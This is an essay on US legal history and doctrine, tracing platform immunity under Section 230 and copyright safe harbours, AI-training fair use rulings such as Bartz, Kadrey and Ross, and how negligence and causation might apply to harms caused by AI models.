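On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It listed "Ken" as the contact and gave the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle. Zeran called AOL that day, and an employee promised to remove the advertisement. More advertisements appeared over the next few days. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and he couldn't change the number because he ran his business from it. After a radio announcer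 in Oklahoma City read the message on air, listeners called with death threats.

Zeran sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, failing to screen out new ones and refusing to publish a retraction. He argued that Section 230 protected AOL only until he told it about the posts. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, disagreed and held that Section 230 barred any claim that would make a service liable for information from a third party, whether or not the service knew about it.

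The court's reasons were mostly practical. Each complaint would force a service to investigate, decide whether the statement was libellous, and immediately choose whether to keep it. Since only keeping a post would carry a risk, services would delete lawful posts too. Anyone who disliked what someone else had written could create grounds for a lawsuit just by complaining. A service that screened its own boards would also learn about more bad material and so face more liability, the same problem Stratton had created.

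The following year Congress adopted for copyright much the same system that the Fourth Circuit had called an "impossible burden" for libel. Suppose a user posted a lie about a neighbour and a pirated song on the same site, and both victims complained. The site could ignore the neighbour, but if it ignored the song's owner, it lost its safe harbour and risked heavy damages. This difference is partly justified, because a site can compare a song with the original but usually can't tell whether an accusation is true. Whyte had made a similar point in Netcom, where the texts carried copyright notices, although he admitted that a service may find fair use hard to judge.

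As early as March 1998, an article in the Journal of Internet Law, *Zeran v. AOL* (1998), argued that the Fourth Circuit's reading was simply wrong, but other courts followed it. The Florida Supreme Court's *Doe v. AOL* recounts that a Florida trial judge dismissed claims against AOL based on distributor liability and breach of a statute, and that a state appeals court found the dismissal consistent with Zeran. A California appeals court tried to revive distributor liability, but the California Supreme Court overruled it in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, which calls Zeran the leading case. A note in Open Casebook, an online collection of teaching materials, says that "virtually every case since" has followed Zeran.

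None of these courts had to follow the Fourth Circuit, whose rulings don't bind other federal appeals courts or state courts. They probably agreed with it partly because its practical arguments applied to any large message board, whoever was suing. Another reason was that a court that disagreed would have attracted plaintiffs from everywhere, since people can read a post in any state. Over time, more companies came to rely on the Fourth Circuit's interpretation, so changing it would have been more disruptive.

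The Supreme Court also left the early reading of Section 230 in place. When it finally heard a case on the law, Gonzalez v. Google, in 2023, it decided the case on other grounds. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* (Ryan, 2024) quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who observed at the hearing that the appeals courts had unanimously agreed on how to read the text and asked whether it would be better to put the burden of changing it on Congress. By then, the agreement that had begun with Zeran had become an argument for keeping that reading. *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* is more critical, and attributes the law's ambiguity to a series of errors by Congress, the lower courts and the Supreme Court. Zeran's survival is good evidence of how much a first appellate ruling can matter, but weak evidence that the ruling was right.

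### Two attempts to measure the effects

Ardia (2010), in *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels*, made the first systematic count of Section 230 cases, analysing the 184 decisions that courts had issued in about the law's first thirteen years. More than a third of the claims survived the Section 230 defence. Courts took nearly a year on average to rule on the defence, so even the services that won had legal bills. Ardia also found that judges were "haphazard" in applying the law.

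This is consistent with nearly every court having followed Zeran, because courts could agree that a complaint made no difference and still disagree about whether Section 230 applied at all, for example when the service had written some of the material itself. Courts also applied Section 230 far beyond libel. Ardia notes that judges used it to block claims ranging from housing discrimination to unfair competition. Zeran's rule could apply to all of these claims because Congress had covered them in a single provision.

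A claim that survives the defence can still fail later, so the survival of a third of claims doesn't mean that a third of plaintiffs won. The count also leaves out people who never sued because a lawyer told them that Section 230 made it pointless. There may have been many of them, and omitting them understates how much the law protected services.

A later review by the Internet Association, a trade group, covered more than 500 cases and concluded that Section 230 was working as Congress had intended, a conclusion that suited the group's interests. Goldman (2020), in *Comments on the Internet Association's Empirical Study of Section 230 Cases*, welcomed the review as a fresh look but warned that its method had limitations.

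The other measurement is about money. In 2006 Cablevision, a cable company, announced a video recorder that stored customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of in their homes. Studios and broadcasters sued, and they won in March 2007, but a federal appeals court in New York reversed the decision in August 2008. People in the industry saw the reversal as good news for cloud computing, since cloud companies also keep customers' files on their own servers.

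Lerner (2017), in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment*, asked whether investors reacted to the ruling. He calculated the share of all venture investment in information technology that went to 243 cloud companies in each quarter from 2006 to 2010. He then compared the United States with the European Union, where the ruling had no force. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in Europe to estimate what would have happened in the United States without the ruling.

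| Cloud companies' share of IT venture investment | Before the ruling | From the quarter of the ruling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.19% | 6.35% | +3.16 points |
| European Union | 1.17% | 1.76% | +0.59 points |
| Difference between the two changes | | | +2.57 points |

Lerner estimated that the extra 2.57 percentage points were worth about $730 million to American cloud companies over two and a half years. Other versions of the calculation produced figures as high as about $1.3 billion. The result held when he controlled for economic growth and broadband use, and when he replaced the EU with the rest of the world. He found no similar rise among internet companies in general, which the ruling should have affected less.

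The European comparison rests on very little investment, though. EU cloud companies received an average of only $7.0 million a quarter before the ruling and $8.9 million after it, against $131.0 million and $184.7 million in the United States, so one large European deal could have changed the result substantially. The calculation uses only 40 observations, one for each region in each of 20 quarters. Lerner also found some of his companies on lists of promising cloud firms published between 2009 and 2011, so the sample may favour firms that did well after the ruling. The American share had been rising for years, although he found no upward trend relative to Europe just before the decision. Cablevision was losing its case for more than a year of the "before" period, so part of the increase could be investors returning after a scare.

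The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, paid for the study. Its members included Google and Microsoft, IP-Watch reported. Lerner's most striking claim, that the extra investment may equal $2 billion to $5 billion of ordinary research spending, also needs the most caution. He bases it on an earlier estimate of how venture capital affected patents in manufacturing, mostly in the 1980s. A related working paper, *Lost in the Clouds*, strengthens the basic finding. It adds French and German rulings against technology firms, compares different parts of the United States, and also suggests that such rulings affect investment.

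If Lerner is roughly right, one appellate ruling on copyright, Cablevision, moved hundreds of millions of dollars within a few years. An early fair use victory could likewise help AI developers grow before any appeals court has ruled on a death linked to a chatbot. That would affect the industry's size, but nothing in the study suggests that Cablevision changed how courts treated injuries.

### How long the answers lasted

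Both arrangements held for more than twenty-five years, and both are now weaker. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in Anderson v. TikTok that the app's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. In April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts let the state's claims against Meta over the design of Instagram go ahead. Mass Law Blog's *Commonwealth v. Meta* concludes that Section 230 motions no longer end cases as reliably as they once did.

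On the copyright side, Netcom's ruling on direct infringement has survived better than its ruling on notice. Judge Whyte thought a service could be liable if it kept helping after a warning. Since Cox v. Sony, such knowledge is no longer enough for contributory infringement. Justice Sotomayor wrote that internet providers now face no "realistic probability" of secondary liability, whatever they know. Cox's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the DMCA safe harbour would not "do anything at all" under such a rule. The majority replied that the safe harbours had only ever been a defence and did not create liability. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could examine whether services stop complying with the safe harbours' conditions.

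Copyright has therefore moved towards the result in Zeran, almost thirty years later. In either field, a service can now often ignore a complaint without becoming liable for what its user did. But the majority in Cox relied on the Supreme Court's earlier copyright cases on the Betamax recorder and Grokster, not on Section 230. As in 1995, the two fields became more alike with little sign that one had borrowed from the other.

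This history supports the separation view more than the other two, though less firmly than it might seem to. Early rulings strongly influenced their own fields but had very little effect on others. Zeran governed Section 230 for a generation, and Netcom influenced both later judges and Congress. But Congress separated defamation from copyright in February 1996, less than three months after Netcom, so nobody can know whether the courts would otherwise have developed Cubby and Netcom into a single rule about notice. Whyte's footnote suggests not, but Cubby's use of an obscenity case shows that judges do borrow across subjects when a constitutional principle applies to both. Congress hasn't yet drawn a comparable line between AI copyright and AI injury claims.

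### Where the comparison with AI fails

The platforms in these cases carried other people's words. An outside firm wrote Rumorville, Erlich chose what to post about Scientology, and an anonymous prankster advertised the T-shirts. The judges relied on this. Whyte thought it unnecessary to make Netcom a direct infringer partly because Erlich was already liable for the same copies. The Fourth Circuit said that the original author of a libel would still be accountable, although Zeran complained that AOL's poor records had made it impossible to identify the person who had posted about him. When a chatbot encourages someone to commit suicide, no other person has written the message, so if the developer isn't liable, there may be nobody to sue.

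The volume of content is a weaker defense for an AI developer than it was for a platform. Prodigy couldn't easily read 60,000 messages a day from strangers, and the Fourth Circuit thought AOL couldn't screen millions of messages. An AI developer can't read every answer either, but its own system produces the answers, and it can retrain that system.

AI developers also have no general immunity from injury claims. Courts across the country followed Zeran because they were interpreting the same sentence in a federal statute. Injury claims rest mostly on state law, so a single ruling on negligence is unlikely to spread in the same way. The first appellate ruling on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers would have the best chance of matching Zeran's influence, because every court would again be interpreting the same text. Ryan predicted in 2024 that courts would deny Section 230 protection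 to AI systems that materially contribute to creating the content.

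## Does a right to train protect the developer of a dangerous model?

AI developers lack immunity from injury claims, and the fair use rulings don't directly give them a substitute, because fair use is a defence only to copyright infringement. A company that wins on fair use has shown only that it owes the copyright owner nothing for that copying. Its lawyers could still borrow the judges' reasoning to argue that, if the law lets a company train a model on almost any text, a court shouldn't treat the training as wrongful just because someone later came to harm. How much this argument would help depends on what the judges decided.

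### Three rulings on training

From early 2021, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. In 2024 it also began buying printed books by the million, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. It kept both the downloads and the scans in a permanent central library, from which engineers chose sets of books to train the models behind its chatbot, Claude. Three authors sued, and in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Judge Alsup ruled separately on the training and on the library.

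He called the training "quintessentially transformative" because its purpose was to produce new text, not to replace the books. On market effect, he assumed that Claude would lead to a flood of competing books, but held that copyright doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. He also assumed that a market in training licences could develop, but held that the authors had no right to its income. Scanning the purchased books was fair use on the narrower ground that each scan simply replaced a paper copy. He held that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, and ordered a trial on damages. He did not decide whether engineers had lawfully made other copies from the library for purposes besides training.

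Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books, but after the question reached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the company used pirated collections instead. It downloaded at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen authors who sued, and used them to train Llama, a general-purpose language model. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), decided in the Northern District of California two days after *Bartz*, Judge Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative. But he considered market effect more important, and thought that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in most cases.

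Meta won anyway, because the authors had made the wrong arguments. They said Llama could repeat parts of their books, but even prompts designed to extract memorised text produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks. They also claimed lost licensing fees, which Chhabria rejected much as Alsup had. He thought they should have argued "market dilution", the theory that a model trained on books can generate so many competing books that human authors lose sales, even if none of the new books copies theirs. The authors hadn't mentioned this in their complaint and offered no meaningful evidence of it.

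Chhabria stressed that he had not found Meta's training lawful in general, and that his ruling affected only these thirteen authors. He also left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books by uploading pieces of them while it downloaded others. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarizes the outcome as "Fair use found". A judge in an injury case who read only that summary would overestimate how much the decision helps developers.

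The only appellate ruling went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a judgment. A contractor for Ross turned thousands of headnotes into questions for about 25,000 memos, and paired each question with relevant and irrelevant passages from judgments. Ross trained its software on the memos. The software answered questions by returning passages from a bank of about ten million judgments that anyone was free to copy, and it wrote no text of its own.

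Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc.*, revised his own 2023 opinion and ruled for Thomson Reuters, finding that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he counted harm to both the market for legal research and a potential market for AI training data. Both California judges refused to count the second kind of harm.

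Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Its lawyer told the judges that the case put "the core technology of the AI revolution" in question. One judge soon interrupted to ask about market effect, according to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript. On 29 September 2026 the court ruled for Thomson Reuters. Writing for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough to be copyrighted, and that Ross's use was unfair because it hoped to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

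The Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. People disagree about its reach. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross's software was not generative, that headnotes are not very creative, and that the two products competed directly. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, still sees a warning for chatbot developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use. The case did not involve a generative model, so no appeals court has yet decided whether the developer of one can claim fair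 use.

### The motions in Manhattan

Judge Stein may rule next. The publishers in his case assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Hendrix reports that OpenAI and Microsoft argue their models learn from the works rather than reproduce them, while the publishers say the companies' unlicensed copying produces rival products.

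Unlike Alsup, Stein has evidence of copied outputs to consider. OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The news publishers also object to how the chatbots retrieve articles when answering questions, which is a separate use from training (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026).

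Several outside briefs attack market dilution. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that individual rights are "a poor fit" for such speculative collective harms. Sag, a law professor who supports neither side, accepts that indirect substitution could count in the right circumstances. In Kadrey, Chhabria had considered an earlier article by Sag and disagreed with it on this point.

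While the Ross appeal was pending, Ross pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement on AI and fair use. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, and the court ruled against Ross anyway. In Manhattan, OpenAI quotes the US government among 20 briefs in favour of fair use, Rijo reports. The government's view may carry some weight with Stein, but he is free to reject it. It would carry much less in a wrongful death case, because the Justice Department has no special authority over a state's negligence law.

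### Can lawful outputs count against training?

The plaintiffs in Bartz, unlike the music publishers who sued Anthropic over lyrics, didn't claim that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. Anthropic's filters kept copied text from reaching users. Judge Alsup returned to this point several times, and wrote that infringing outputs would have made it "a different case". So the ruling most favourable to developers depends on the assumption that nothing unlawful reached the public. A developer can't easily rely on that assumption after a death, when the family sues over what the chatbot told someone.

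Ross's outputs were lawful in themselves because they came from judgments that anyone may copy. Ross still lost because it had used Westlaw's headnotes to build a competing service. Some law firms had switched to that service.

Chhabria went furthest in Kadrey, where he reasoned that a judge can hold millions of lawful outputs against the training that made them possible. This approach might appeal to someone worried about diffuse harm from chatbots. A plaintiff might claim, for example, that a company trained its chatbot on emotionally intense dialogue and that teenagers in general became lonelier, even though no single message broke any law. The court would have to judge the training by the total effect of those messages, as Chhabria wanted to do with books.

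Parts of Judge Chhabria's reasoning in Kadrey v. Meta would help a plaintiff who blames a model's harm on hazardous training data. Meta argued that courts had never counted this kind of competition before, and he answered that they can't ignore an obvious harm from a new technology because the issue hasn't come up. He also measured the harm to authors against a world where companies trained models without copyrighted books, not a world without language models. The plaintiff would similarly need to compare the model with one trained without the hazardous data.

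But Meta's liability would come from copying the books, not from dilution. Meta accepted that it had copied them, and unauthorised copying is a wrong unless the company has an excuse such as fair use. Harm to the market matters because it can defeat that excuse. The teenagers in the imaginary suit have no separate wrong like copying to rely on, so they would have to show that the diffuse harm itself gives them a claim. A judge deciding fair use can also consider what would happen if many companies behaved as Meta did, whereas an injured person normally has to connect the injury to a particular company's conduct.

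The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* lost. Judge Chhabria asked whether Llama could write competing books at all, whether those books competed with the plaintiffs' books in particular, how many sales the plaintiffs would lose, and how much of the loss came from training on copyrighted work. A negligence case raises roughly the same questions about causation, with dangerous advice in place of books and injuries in place of sales. Chhabria required the plaintiffs to provide evidence on these questions even though the defendant bears the overall burden of proving fair use. An injured plaintiff bears the burden of proving causation from the start and could expect at least as much difficulty.

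Sag's objection also applies more strongly to injury law, which mostly deals with one person's loss at a time. The main exception is public nuisance, a claim for interference with rights the public shares. States have used it against opioid makers, with mixed results. The market dilution argument therefore seems more useful to a regulator or a state attorney general than to a family.

### Fair use and negligence, step by step

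A developer gains little in an injury case from a copyright ruling that training is allowed, because injury law already treats training a model as lawful by default. In a copyright case, the company must justify its copying once the owner proves it, but in a negligence case it doesn't have to justify its conduct until the plaintiff has proved every element of the claim.

The next step in fair use is to ask whether the copying served a different purpose from the original work. This has very little to do with danger. A virology textbook exists to teach students. A chatbot that used the book to help an attacker would serve a very different purpose, so it would probably look more transformative than one that recited the book. Chhabria also suggested that training for non-profit purposes such as national security might be fair use despite some market dilution, though a model built for national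 security could be more dangerous than one that writes romance novels.

Judges then consider how much the company took. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books, or without any books, by spending more on writers and engineers. He still found the copying "reasonably necessary", because a model needs an enormous amount of text and any one book was about as reasonable a choice as another. In a negligence case, the plaintiff would ask a narrower question, such as whether the company should have left out a particular category of documents. Needing a lot of text doesn't explain why the company needed that category.

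Courts can weigh a model's benefits under both copyright and injury law, but more kinds of benefit count under injury law. Chhabria gave weight to the ways Llama might help people create new expression, and very little to its ability to help someone with their taxes. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could consider both, along with medical research and the model's other benefits. Developers may therefore do better on this point under negligence than under fair use.

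Courts weigh different harms in fair use and negligence cases. In fair use, they consider harm to the market for the copyrighted work, so a developer's defence would be no weaker if its model had contributed to thousands of deaths. In a negligence suit, those deaths would be the basis of the claim.

A developer that loses a copyright or injury suit usually has to pay money. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that copyright losses would stop the development of AI, and noted Meta's own forecast that generative AI would bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. An injury lawyer could quote him in response to a developer that warned that wrongful death suits would end AI research.

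The plaintiffs in Kadrey included a negligence claim, which Chhabria dismissed early in the case. That dismissal shouldn't discourage injured people from suing, because federal copyright law generally displaces state claims that are really complaints about copying, and a claim over a death is not one.

### A worked example

Judge Learned Hand, whose 1930 copyright opinion Alsup cites in Bartz, set out the best-known formula in negligence law in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his test, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more accurate to multiply *L* by how much the precaution lowers *P*.

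All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer is about to train a model on text that includes papers that could help someone release a dangerous pathogen. Removing the papers would cost $20 million, made up of $4 million for software and expert reviewers and $16 million in lost value because the model would do legitimate biology work less well. A release would cause $40 billion of harm. Without filtering, the chance that someone uses the model to cause one is 10 in 10,000. The table shows the results for a filter that works well and for one that works badly because the model can piece together the missing facts from other texts.

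| | Filter works well | Filter works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of filtering | $20 million | $20 million |
| Chance of a release without filtering | 10 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Chance of a release with filtering | 4 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |
| Expected harm avoided | $24 million | $8 million |
| Careless not to filter? | Yes | No |

Suppose a court has already ruled that training on these papers is transformative. That ruling doesn't change the cost of the filter, the chance of a release, or the number of people a release would kill. The court compared the purpose of the papers with the purpose of the model, and the formula includes neither purpose.

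A developer's best reply would be about *B*. A transformative model is often useful, and filtering might make it less so. But the court would need to know how much worse the model would be without these particular papers, and a ruling that the model as a whole serves a new purpose doesn't measure that.

A copyright defeat could affect the calculation more than a victory. If training on the papers were not fair use and a licence cost $6 million, leaving them out would save that money and reduce the net burden of filtering to $14 million. This would strengthen the case against the developer with the better filter, but the developer would still win with the worse one.

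The facts recorded in copyright cases can be more useful to a plaintiff than the rulings. In Bartz, Judge Alsup recorded that Anthropic could delete a book from a training set while cleaning the text, including when it had a reason to exclude that whole category of books. Its engineers also compared the results of training on different mixes of books. A plaintiff could use this kind of evidence to argue that filtering is practical and inexpensive, though its relevance to another company's model would be open to dispute.

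Rarity also matters differently in copyright and safety cases. PayAuthors reports OpenAI's figure of 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or 1.2 per million. This low rate helps OpenAI in the copyright case, because a few stray passages are unlikely to replace a newspaper. If dangerous answers were equally rare, a service with a billion chats a month would still give 1,200 of them. Whether that was careless would depend on how much harm they did and what it would have cost to prevent them.

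Courts rarely put numbers into Hand's formula, and nobody has reliable numbers for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A company also can't pay more than it has, so a possible loss of $40 billion gives a small developer less reason to be careful than the formula implies. The formula still shows what a plaintiff and a developer would have to argue about, and the copyright rulings leave almost all of it undecided.

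### The case for negligence

Legal scholars have mostly opposed negligence as the main rule for AI, and many prefer strict liability, which applies even to careful companies. Ramakrishnan defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, mainly because foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind modern chatbots, do so many different things that the law needs a flexible standard. He also wants the standard to give weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. Strict liability makes developers pay for harm but gives them no credit for benefits they can't charge for, so it could discourage useful work. Product liability may not cover some of what developers do, such as publishing a model for anyone to download or using one only inside the company.

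Ramakrishnan proposes that courts make two changes to negligence law, the first to the duty of care. Courts readily recognise a duty not to cause physical injury, but are more cautious about purely financial or emotional harm. He wants them to allow claims for those harms when a model does something much like a serious wrong committed by a person. If an AI agent defrauded a pensioner, for example, the developer couldn't avoid liability just because the pensioner lost only money.

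His second change would let a plaintiff take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to be as safe as people could legitimately expect. Product liability already has a similar rule for malfunctions. The change would help plaintiffs substantially, because outsiders rarely know which training decision produced a particular behaviour.

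A developer could object that these duties are too broad. When it trains a general-purpose model, it doesn't know who will use it or for what, and a duty to everyone the model might affect would be close to unlimited. The objection is weaker at release than at the start of training, because by release the developer has usually tested the model and knows some of the dangerous things it can do. It can then foresee kinds of harm, even if it can't foresee particular victims.

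Causation is the more serious problem for a claim about training. A model learns from trillions of fragments of text, and the same dangerous fact may appear in thousands of places. To show that one set of documents caused the harm, a plaintiff would ideally train a second model without them and compare the two, which would be far too expensive for most families. Experiments on smaller models would be cheaper but easier to dispute. The developer could also argue that the attacker would have found the information in a library or through a competitor's chatbot. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would not solve this, because it replaces only the evidence that the developer was careless. The plaintiff still has to prove that the model's behaviour led to the injury.

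Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to investigate the dangers of their own models, or not to tell anyone what they find. Bartz helps explain why they might worry, because Alsup's opinion quoted Anthropic's chief executive describing book buying as a "legal/practice/business slog". An engineer's written warning that a model is dangerous could likewise become evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event isn't enough, and that governments urgently need to make sure developers look for risks before anyone gets hurt.

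### A suit that doesn't wait for an output

Four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, are suing AI developers in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026, they asked the court to halt the development of frontier models, the most advanced kind. They don't have to wait until a chatbot harms someone, because they are seeking an order to stop rather than compensation. This makes their suit the closest safety counterpart to Bartz and Kadrey, where the complaint was also about building the model.

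A fair use victory would give the developers no defence, since the organisations aren't complaining about copying. The developers' better arguments concern standing and remedy. A private plaintiff under the California law has to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which is difficult when most of the feared harm is in the future. An order to stop development would also be drastic. Even Chhabria, who thought most unlicensed training was probably illegal, expected companies to pay for licences and carry on. A judge would have to find development itself unfair and then decide which models to stop, with no particular injury to guide the decision.

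If the suit gets past its early stages, it will show that a court can judge development by its predicted results, which would help safety claims more than anything in Kadrey. An early dismissal would prove less, because a judge could reject these plaintiffs or this remedy and still allow a damages claim after an accident.

### Why piracy was so expensive

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial only over the pirated books. Alsup had also said that buying a book later wouldn't excuse stealing it first. Copyright owners can claim statutory damages without proving a loss, usually $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If 500,000 books had qualified, a round number for illustration, Anthropic could have owed between $375 million and $75 billion.

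Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025. Assuming 500,000 books, the $1.5 billion settlement comes to $3,000 a book, which is four times the usual minimum for statutory damages and a small fraction of the maximum. The deal covers only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, which lists the settlement as ongoing. A judge must give final approval to a class settlement like this before it binds authors who didn't take part in the suit.

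The two California judges disagreed on the point that put pressure on Anthropic. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria thought a court should judge a download by its eventual purpose, and since Meta's purpose was training, he held that its downloads were fair use too. Anthropic might have paid far less if Chhabria had heard its case. Sag is closer to Chhabria and urges Stein to consider the source of the books as part of the analysis of market effect.

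Injury law has no close equivalent to copyright's statutory damages. A family has to prove its own loss, and no statute sets a minimum award for each dangerous answer. Juries can add punitive damages for reckless conduct, but generally only after the plaintiff has proved an injury. Thousands of injury claims are also harder to combine in one class action, because each person's history and conversations are different. The nearest equivalent is probably the civil penalty that many state consumer protection laws impose for each violation. Those penalties usually go to the government, and because they punish deception or unfairness, they may not reflect how dangerous a model is.

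The settlement also gave Anthropic no reason to change what its models learned. The company could already get the same books lawfully by buying and scanning them, and a model learns as much about poisons from a purchased book as from a pirated copy.

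## Who makes an AI output: the developer or the user?

Because a chatbot answers only when prompted, a developer sued over an answer, whether a copied lyric or advice on an attack, can argue that the user requested it. Copyright judges have heard versions of this argument for thirty years, mostly from companies whose machines copied whatever customers chose. In injury cases, the argument comes up both when the developer claims immunity under Section 230 and when the judge considers what caused the harm.

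### The customer and the machine

The volitional conduct rule grew out of Netcom, in which Judge Whyte compared an internet provider to the owner of a public copying machine. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York applied the rule to Cablevision's remote video recorder. A customer chose a programme with a remote control, and Cablevision's servers recorded it without any employee taking part. The court held that the customer made the copy, just as the owner of a home video recorder does. It reasoned that a shop assistant who is asked to copy a document chooses to operate the copier, while a machine that automatically obeys a customer's commands involves no such choice.

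Cablevision won partly because it had little control over the content. It chose which channels to carry but not the programs they showed. The court noted that a company offering video on demand has more control because it picks each title in advance. The studios had also agreed to claim only direct infringement, so their claim over the recordings failed once the court found that customers made them.

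AI companies argue that a model is like Cablevision's recorder. The comparison is fair in one respect, because no employee reads the prompt or picks the answer. But Cablevision's customer recorded a programme that a channel was already airing, whereas a chatbot's user types a few words and gets back text they may never have seen, from a model the developer trained.

Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet through tiny rented antennas. In 2014, the Supreme Court held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, because it closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had meant to cover. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented and would have applied the volitional conduct rule. He wrote that a copy shop and a video-on-demand service both respond automatically to customers, but the video service chooses the content. A chatbot developer is somewhere between the two, because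 it chooses the training text, usually in enormous batches, but doesn't offer users a catalogue.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, connected the rule to injury law in a 2017 case about Giganews, a Usenet provider. It explained that "volition" here means proximate cause, the requirement in injury law that a defendant's conduct be closely enough connected to the harm, and has little to do with anyone's will. A copyright judge in California who decides who made an AI output is therefore applying a test related to the one a judge would apply in a wrongful death case. An injury lawyer could reasonably cite the copyright ruling, though other courts would not have to follow it.

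### Anthropic and the music publishers

The leading American case on this point is Concord v. Anthropic, which music publishers brought in 2023 and which Judge Eumi Lee is hearing in California. *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (Hailey et al., 2026) asks her to rule without a trial that Anthropic infringed the copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs. The publishers say Claude produced exact or nearly exact copies of all 499 when investigators asked for them directly, and also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct requests, such as prompts for adaptations.

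The publishers argue that Anthropic acted with volition because it selected the lyrics as training data and set off the copying that delivered them to users. They cite Ninth Circuit decisions under which a company acts with volition if it controls the copying or selects the material. They also cite a California trial judge who found that automatic steps can be volitional when a company designed its software to carry them out for profit. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Cablevision decision, because Cablevision had also designed its recorder for profit.

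Their best point is that blaming users for the results of indirect requests would punish them for infringements "they never requested and could not control". A user who asks for a new song about heartbreak might get the chorus of an existing one, which they didn't choose and may not even recognise. By contrast, Cablevision's customer always knew which programme the machine would record.

In April 2026 Anthropic renewed its argument that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and added that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs in dispute, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). A copyright owner can't infringe its own copyright, and neither can an agent acting with its permission, so if the publishers' agents made those copies, there may be no infringer at all. But the publishers cite decisions that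 held companies liable for supplying copies to a copyright owner's investigator.

Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that in March 2025 Lee dismissed the publishers' claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, because the publishers hadn't shown that any user had infringed. After they amended their complaint, she let key parts of the case go ahead that October. The publishers dropped the claims about users in April 2026 (Concord Music Group, 2026). Their case over the outputs now depends entirely on persuading Lee that Anthropic itself made the copies. The studios relied on the same kind of argument against Cablevision and lost. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports that in August the publishers also argued that Anthropic's guardrails prove it controls what Claude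 writes.

Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026. She appeared open to the fair use defence and thought "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in the case (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) recorded no decision by 24 October, and none seems to have followed by early December.

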